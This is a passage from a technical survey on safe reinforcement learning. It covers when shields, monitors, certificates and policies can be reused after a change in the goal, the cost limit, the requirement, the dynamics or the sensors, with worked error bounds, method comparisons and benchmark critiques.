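The filter removed all collisions and raised the success rate of every policy, although plain PPO's gain of 2.8 points is well within the variation between runs. Plain PPO still showed the clearest benefit, because it collided on about one run in nine without the filter, while the other two policies had almost no collisions to prevent. Their collision rates may be fractions that the table labels as percentages, since a rate of 0.001% would mean one collision in 100,000 runs. The overview does not give the number of runs, which is needed to turn the zeros in the last column into an upper bound on the collision rate.

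## Reusing constraints, shields and proofs on new tasks

Suppose the operator has shielded, monitored and verified the drone in one city and now wants to fly it in another. The new task may differ in its goal, its cost limit, its safety requirement, the dynamics of the environment or the observations the drone receives. Each kind of change invalidates only part of the earlier work.

| What changes | Cost function | Policy | Shield | Monitor | Certificate for the policy |
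|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | keep | retrain | keep | keep | redo |
| Cost limit | keep | retest, perhaps retrain | keep the risks, change the threshold | keep | keep if the proven bound meets the new limit |
| Requirement | rewrite | retrain | recompute from the same model | rebuild from the new formula | redo |
| Dynamics | keep | retest, perhaps retrain | redo unless the model covers the change | keep | redo unless the proof covers the change |
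| Observations | keep if it depends on the true state | retrain | keep the risks, redo the link to the sensors | check the labels | redo |

A shield can be reused for a new goal because engineers compute it from the dynamics and the safety requirement, without using the reward. The same is true of a backup policy trained only for safety. A certificate for a trained policy applies only to that policy, so it does not cover a new policy required by a new goal. Reuse also assumes that the new goal keeps the drone inside the area that the model covers.

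The cost limit is often the easiest thing to change. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* computes the risk of every action once for a given model and requirement, and the user sets the threshold afterwards. The shields that Heck and colleagues build from a log are an exception, because they check each choice against a particular limit. A certificate that the crash probability is at most 0.14% remains valid for any limit of 0.14% or higher.

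When a requirement changes, engineers must redo most of the work unless the old requirement implies the new one. A drone that always lands within 30 steps of loading also lands within 40, so everything built for the 30-step rule still works. If the new deadline is 20 steps, the engineers can keep their model of the wind but must build a new automaton and recalculate the risks.

When the dynamics change, the cost function can be reused because a crash is just as harmful as before. An ordinary monitor can also be reused because it checks events that have already happened. A predictive monitor may need to be recalibrated, since the distance at which a Simplex system switches controllers depends on how well the drone brakes, and a conformal margin depends on prediction errors from past flights.

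Errors caused by new observations are the hardest to notice. A shield needs a user-written function that maps each observation to a state in the shield's model. If a new camera shifts the estimated position by one cell, the shield will look up the risk for the wrong cell, even though its risk values are correct.

### How small model errors add up

Suppose the second city's wind differs only slightly from the first's. For every state and action, the real probability of any set of next states is within 0.01 of the model's. Let $\epsilon$ be this largest error and $T$ the number of steps. Then

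$$\big|\Pr_{\text{real}}[\text{violation}]-\Pr_{\text{model}}[\text{violation}]\big|\le T\epsilon.$$

We can see why by starting with a flight that follows the model at every step and replacing the model's probabilities with the real ones, one step at a time. Each replacement moves at most 0.01 of probability between outcomes. The probability of a violation given any outcome is between 0 and 1, so each replacement changes the overall violation probability by at most 0.01. After 50 replacements, the total change is at most 0.5.

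This is close to the worst case. If the crash risk is zero in the model but 1% per step for the real drone, a drone whose shield appeared to guarantee complete safety would crash on $1-0.99^{50}\approx39.5\%$ of 50-step flights.

Engineers can also use the bound in reverse to find the largest acceptable error per step. If the calculated risk is 1% and the limit is 3%, the margin of 2 percentage points allows an error of 0.02/50 = 0.0004 per step over 50 steps. The bound is pessimistic when most errors are harmless. If a wrong prediction can affect safety at only 3 of the 50 steps, an error of 0.01 per step changes the risk by at most 3 percentage points.

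### Changing the limit without retraining

A policy can take the cost limit as an input. The remaining allowance in *Sauté RL* works this way for limits within the training range. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a transformer offline, on a fixed set of recorded episodes, to predict the next action from recent history and two targets: the reward still to earn and the cost still to incur. After each step, the program subtracts the observed reward and cost from the targets. A robot that starts with a cost target of 20 and incurs a cost of 3 continues with a target of 17.

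Plain training of this kind teaches the network to match its targets, although a cost limit is a ceiling. It also fails if the operator asks for a combination that the recordings hardly contain, such as very high reward at very low cost. Bai and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the mismatch between target and result is at most

$$\varepsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\Big)H^2,$$

where $H$ is the length of the episode, $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a step departs from its usual outcome and $\alpha$ is the share of recorded behaviour that achieves exactly the requested reward and cost. For 100 steps and $\varepsilon=0.00001$, the expression is 2.2 if 5% of the recorded episodes match the request. If one in a thousand matches, it is about 100, which says nothing when the cost is at most 1 per step.

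As printed, the theorem's inequality for cost limits only how far the cost can fall below the target, but an operator needs to know how far it can rise above the target. A similar argument should limit the rise too, because the cost of each step is bounded.

The paper's method, RCDT, extends plain training by giving more weight to recorded episodes with high reward and low cost, favouring actions with high predicted reward, and penalising predicted cost with a coefficient that adjusts itself like a Lagrange multiplier. The team tested it on 34 tasks, using one policy per task for all three cost limits. The table compares it with the plain version, CDT, and with TraC, which needs a separate policy for each limit. Costs are fractions of the limit, so a value above 1 means a violation.

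| Tasks | CDT reward | CDT cost | TraC reward | TraC cost | RCDT reward | RCDT cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 in SafetyGym | 0.55 | 1.09 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 8 in BulletSafetyGym | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 9 in MetaDrive | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

RCDT exceeded the limit on 5 of the 34 tasks and CDT on 11. However, each score is the cost divided by the limit, averaged over three limits, which can hide a policy whose cost doesn't change with the limit. On SafetyGym the limits were 20, 40 and 80. A policy that always incurs a cost of 32 would score 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4, an average of 0.93, and would count as safe despite exceeding the strictest limit by 60%. An operator who plans to change the limit in service should therefore test the policy at each setting.

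### Following rules the agent has never seen

A new goal or requirement can also be an input to the policy if someone writes it in temporal logic. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, trained agents to follow formulas that did not appear in training. Their method translates a formula into an automaton and finds every path through it that satisfies the formula. Each path becomes a sequence of pairs:

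$$\sigma=\big((A_1^+,A_1^-),\,(A_2^+,A_2^-),\,\dots\big).$$

The agent must first bring about one of the label combinations in $A_1^+$ while avoiding those in $A_1^-$, then do the same for the second pair, and so on. The agent trains on random sequences. It receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for entering a state it should avoid, which also ends the episode.

When the operator supplies a new formula, the program lists the formula's sequences and chooses the one with the highest predicted value. For example, if a drone may deliver to either of two pads but must never cross the park, there are two sequences. The agent takes the danger of crossing the park into account before setting off, so it should choose the pad it can reach without going near the park.

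On 16 complex formulas in three simulated environments, DeepLTL succeeded in 86% to 100% of episodes, while the two earlier methods ranged from 7% to 100% and from 0% to 100%. On five of the six formulas for a robot moving between coloured zones, DeepLTL needed at least 30% fewer steps than whichever earlier method had the higher success rate. But it failed in up to 10% of episodes in this environment, and the success rates don't show whether the robot ran out of time or entered a forbidden zone.

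The −1 is a penalty, so the agent can trade safety for speed. With a discount factor of 0.99, a safe route of 100 steps has an expected return of $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$. A shortcut of 20 steps with a 20% chance of a violation at the end has an expected return of $0.99^{20}\times(0.8-0.2)\approx0.49$. The agent therefore takes the shortcut, even though the formula forbids any violation.

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) introduces GenZ-LTL, a method that treats avoidance as a hard constraint. The method learns a reachability value, which is the worst violation that will follow from a state. Where the agent can still avoid a violation, it maximises reward while keeping that value at or below zero. Elsewhere, it minimises the violation. The boundary between the two kinds of state is unknown, so the method trains with an approximate update similar to CPO's. Although the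 constraint is hard in the problem statement, there is therefore no proof that the trained network satisfies it.

GenZ-LTL also simplifies the agent's observations. Suppose a robot has 360 distance readings for each of eight colours, or 2,880 numbers. A given subgoal depends only on which colour to reach and which to avoid. The program can therefore keep the 360 readings for the target and, in each direction, the shortest distance to any forbidden colour, for a total of 720 numbers. This works only if the sensors for all the colours are alike.

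Solving one subgoal at a time can make the whole route longer. Suppose a drone must visit any pharmacy and then a charger. The nearest pharmacy is 10 metres away but 50 metres from the charger, while another is 15 metres away and only 5 from the charger. An agent that plans only for the first subgoal chooses the nearest pharmacy and flies 60 metres instead of 20, which could matter if the battery is low.

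*Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) compared six such methods in four environments. Reimplementing them in a common framework cut the time to train ten GenZ-LTL policies from 13.4 hours to 3.7 minutes. General methods that plan over the whole formula did worse as the number of propositions grew. The methods that did better with many propositions were short-sighted and needed simplifications tailored to the environment.

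Newer work tries to avoid this choice. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) describes each step of the task as a Boolean formula, so an agent that has learned to achieve $a$ and $b$ separately can use what it learned to achieve both together. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, derive the task description from automata whose states carry structured information about what remains to be done. PlatoLTL, by Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), gives propositions numerical parameters, so "within 5 metres of the pad" and "within 6 metres of the pad" share one description instead of being unrelated symbols.

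Nearly all these agents rely on a correct labelling function. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) addresses the case where nobody has supplied one, and found only one earlier method that handled both unknown labels and unseen tasks. When the labels are known, software can immediately build a monitor for a new formula, but a shield also needs a model of the environment. An agent that accepts any formula therefore does not come with a shield for each one.

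### Learning across a family of tasks

In meta-learning, an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a few episodes. Safe meta-learning adds a cost limit, but if the limit applies to the average over tasks, the agent can meet it and still be dangerous in a few of them.

The number of training tasks also limits what engineers can claim about the next task. If the drone meets its limit in all 30 test cities, it could still fail in up to about 10% of similar cities, at 95% confidence. Flying a million more times in the same 30 cities does not improve this figure. The first episodes in a new city are the riskiest because the policy has not yet adapted. A shield or filter that is valid there should therefore be active from the start.

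Engineers may also want to transfer a constraint inferred from demonstrations. The ten drivers may have avoided the bridge road because it was closed, for example, or because the bridge had a weight limit. The learner can infer nothing about the next town from a closure, but a weight limit may apply to every bridge of the same type. Engineers can distinguish the two explanations only if the demonstrations include lorries of different weights. Any ban that the learner inferred by mistake would also transfer to the new task.

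### When the environment keeps changing

A continual learner keeps updating one policy as tasks change, without separate training and deployment phases, and it may forget old tasks while learning new ones. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) tested whether it also forgets safe behavior.

In one benchmark, a simulated running robot lost and regained its legs every million steps while its speed limit stayed the same. In another, a robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat the sequence, without tipping a coffee mug. Only the goal changed, so the cost function carried over, as expected from the table at the start of this section, but the policies did not. The mug cost of the policy trained with CPO jumped when the task changed from the faucet to the button, and again when the arm returned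 to the button later.

A common defence against forgetting is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which makes important weights of the network harder to change:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2.$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, and $F_i$ estimates how strongly that weight affected the old policy's choice of actions. Coursey and colleagues combined EWC with a reward of $r-5c$ and called the result Safe EWC. In the table below, forgetting is the share of the reward gained on a task that the robot has lost by the time it returns to that task.

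| Method | Running robot: reward | Running robot: forgetting | Running robot: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

No method solved the arm task safely. The methods that completed it kept tipping the mug, and low-cost methods seldom completed it. The rankings by cost are also uncertain, because each result comes from five training runs and most of the costs on the arm task had a standard deviation larger than their mean.

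The experiments do not show how much EWC contributed to safety, because they include PPO with EWC and PPO with both EWC and the penalty, but not PPO with the penalty alone. Another version added the cost to the training loss instead of the reward, and its results match those of PPO with EWC to the last digit. Coursey and colleagues suggest that the added term was too weak. A simpler explanation is that recorded costs don't depend on the network's current weights, so adding them to the loss doesn't change its gradient.

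A third variant gave less protection to weights that had mattered in high-cost situations, in the hope that the robot would forget its unsafe behavior. It still had a cost of 6,294 on the running robot. Coursey and colleagues conclude that future methods should store safety knowledge explicitly. In their tests, they also told each agent when the task changed. A drone facing a gradual change in the wind would first have to detect the change, for example with a monitor that checks the shield's assumptions.

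### Proofs with adjustable parameters

If engineers can foresee which quantities will change, they can leave those quantities as symbols in the proof. Feng and colleagues (2025) derive shields from such parametric proofs. The wall robot shows the idea. If it can brake at $b$ metres per second squared, a speed of $v$ is safe at distance $D$ as long as

$$\frac{v^2}{2b}\le D.$$

The proof works for every positive $b$, so a different floor requires a new value of $b$ but no new proof. If measurements show that $b$ is at least 0.9 on a dry floor, the robot may move at up to 1.9 metres per second when it is two metres from the wall. On a wet floor, where $b$ may be as low as 0.4, the limit at the same distance is 1.26 metres per second.

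The robot needs the new value of $b$ before it reaches the wet floor, because at 1.9 metres per second it would take 4.5 metres to stop there. It is safer to start with the lowest value that the engineers consider possible and allow higher speeds as evidence accumulates. The evidence is statistical, so a lower bound on $b$ that holds with 99% confidence gives a guarantee with the same confidence.

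A parametric proof covers changes in the model's parameters but not in its structure. If the brakes on a new robot respond after a delay, the formula is wrong for every value of $b$. The engineers would have to add the delay to the model, where it could be another parameter, and prove the result again.

### General robot policies

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. One model may get new goals and observations many times a day, so training a separate policy for each job is impractical. SafeVLA (2025) trains such a model under constraints, keeping costs separate from the reward for completing the task.

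A limit on expected cost applies to the average over the instructions and rooms used in training. For example, a robot that incurs no cost on 90 of 100 instructions and a cost of 10 on the other ten exactly meets a limit of 1. If a customer mostly gives the ten difficult instructions, the average cost in that home will be near 10, even though the policy and cost function are the same. Engineers should therefore report costs for each type of instruction and room.

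Checking rules outside the policy avoids some of this dependence. Jackermeier and colleagues mention that Peng and colleagues (2026) evaluate vision-language-action policies with temporal-logic monitors. The same monitor works with any policy and any instruction, as long as its labels are still correct in a new kitchen.

### World models that learn and verify

A more ambitious proposal is to make the model of the environment reusable. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, calls for persistent models that an agent can learn, formally analyse and adapt to new situations. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not report a working system. It has four parts:

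- Software generates the reward from a formal specification, so that training and verification use the same definition of success.
- A verifier works throughout training and can reject an update to the policy. One existing method, safe policy improvement, accepts an update only if it is at least as good as a baseline under every model that fits the data.
- The agent keeps estimating how far its simplified model departs from the real environment and uses the error to decide how far to trust a plan.
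- When the agent meets something new, a language model writes a small program that describes it, and a model checker tests the program against the specification and returns any counterexamples.

Delgrange's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. If a corridor is blocked, the language model revises the specification and the program, the model checker checks both, and the robot plans a new route. In another case, the learned model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered forklifts there. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has better data.

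However, a model checker can prove only that the program meets the specification. If the language model leaves the forklifts out of the program, the proof is correct but a forklift can still hit the robot. The same happens if a perception network labels a forklift as a shelf. Language models also make mistakes in specifications, and automatic checks miss many of them, as the tests of *NeuroNL2LTL* showed.

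Delgrange also suggests rewarding the language model when its programs pass verification. This could make the problem worse, because a program that models a warehouse without its forklifts is easier to verify than one that includes them. The reward would also need to measure how well the program predicts new observations.

The proposal handles errors in the model mainly through calibration. If the measured error is large, the agent can shorten its plans or collect more data. Under the bound from earlier in this section, with an error of 0.01 per step and a margin of 2 percentage points, the guarantee covers only two steps. Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of the error are conservative and often assume that the agent has explored everything or that its data will not change. Those assumptions fail when the agent tries a new shortcut, which is when it most needs the estimate.

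Keeping many plausible models instead of one gives more protection only if at least one of them contains forklifts. Delgrange notes that safe policy improvement needs a lot of data and doesn't yet scale to large environments. The operator can reduce the remaining risk by fixing the safety rules and letting the language model change only the task and the map. A monitor with its own sensors can then report a person or vehicle that is missing from the program. These measures make the model's errors easier to notice, but they do not prove that the model is right.

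### What the benchmarks test

Most benchmark results say little about transfer, because the agent trains and takes its test on the same task.

| Benchmark | What counts as unsafe | What changes between training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | entering hazards, exceeding a speed limit | usually nothing but the layout |
| RCDT's 34 tasks | the same, plus collisions and leaving the road | the cost limit |
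| RECREG's tabular tasks | breaking a rule that an automaton tracks | nothing |
| MiniGridSafe | reaching unsafe states in a grid | whatever the user changes |
| Jaxolotl | breaking the formula, counted as a failed task | the formula |
| Damaged robots and the mug | exceeding a speed limit, tipping the mug | the dynamics or the goal, with further training |

Goodall and Belardinelli ran RECREG's tabular tests with the MASA-Safe-RL library. These tests are appropriate for a claim about learning one task, but they do not evaluate the agent on a second task.

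MiniGridSafe, from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, adds randomness and other agents to a popular set of grid worlds. Its software generates the shield's model from the environment's definition. This saves work, but the model then always matches the environment. To test how a shield handles new dynamics, engineers could compute it for a floor where the agent slips on 5% of steps and then run it on one where the agent slips on 15%.

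A benchmark's cost measure can also mislead, because a robot that barely moves never breaks a speed limit. In the tests by Coursey and colleagues, one method had a low cost of 667 on the running robot largely because it had learned little. Its reward was 505, compared with 2,079 for PPO. A low cost after a change of task is therefore hard to interpret without the reward.

The mug's cost function has a different problem because it adds the mug's tilt in degrees at every step, so a mug lying on its side adds 90 per step. In a 500-step episode, a mug that falls at step 100 and stays down accumulates a cost of about 36,000, while the same spill at step 450 accumulates about 4,500. Engineers who care about the number of spills should count them separately.

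Jaxolotl tests agents on formulas held out from training, so it covers new goals and requirements, but the robot and its world behave as they did in training. None of the suites in the table is set up to change both the requirement and the dynamics without further training of the agent, which is the situation a company faces when it opens in a second city.

### Deciding when to re-establish a guarantee

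Before reusing a safety claim, engineers can go through these questions in order:

1. Can the new task take the system outside the states that the old model covers? If so, extend the model and recompute the shield and any proof.
2. Does the old requirement imply the new one? If not, build a new monitor and recompute the shield. Also check any new formula on example flights.
3. Is the new limit at least as high as the bound already proved or measured? If it is lower, change the shield's threshold and retest the policy. A shield that spreads risk over a whole flight may need rebuilding.
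4. Will episodes last longer? A risk calculated for 20 steps does not cover 50.
5. Do the new dynamics lie within the range that the proof or robust shield allows? If not, multiply the largest error per step by the number of steps. If the result exceeds the safety margin, the old guarantee no longer applies.
6. Has any sensor, camera position or perception network changed? Replay recordings from the new setting and compare the labels with what people see, before relying on the shield or the monitor.
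7. Have the policy's weights changed, even through a short round of fine-tuning? Test results and certificates for the old policy lapse. A shield that checks every action keeps its guarantee, but its effect on the new policy's reward needs a fresh test.
8. Did the margins come from past data, as in conformal prediction? Collect new calibration flights if the policy or the conditions have changed.
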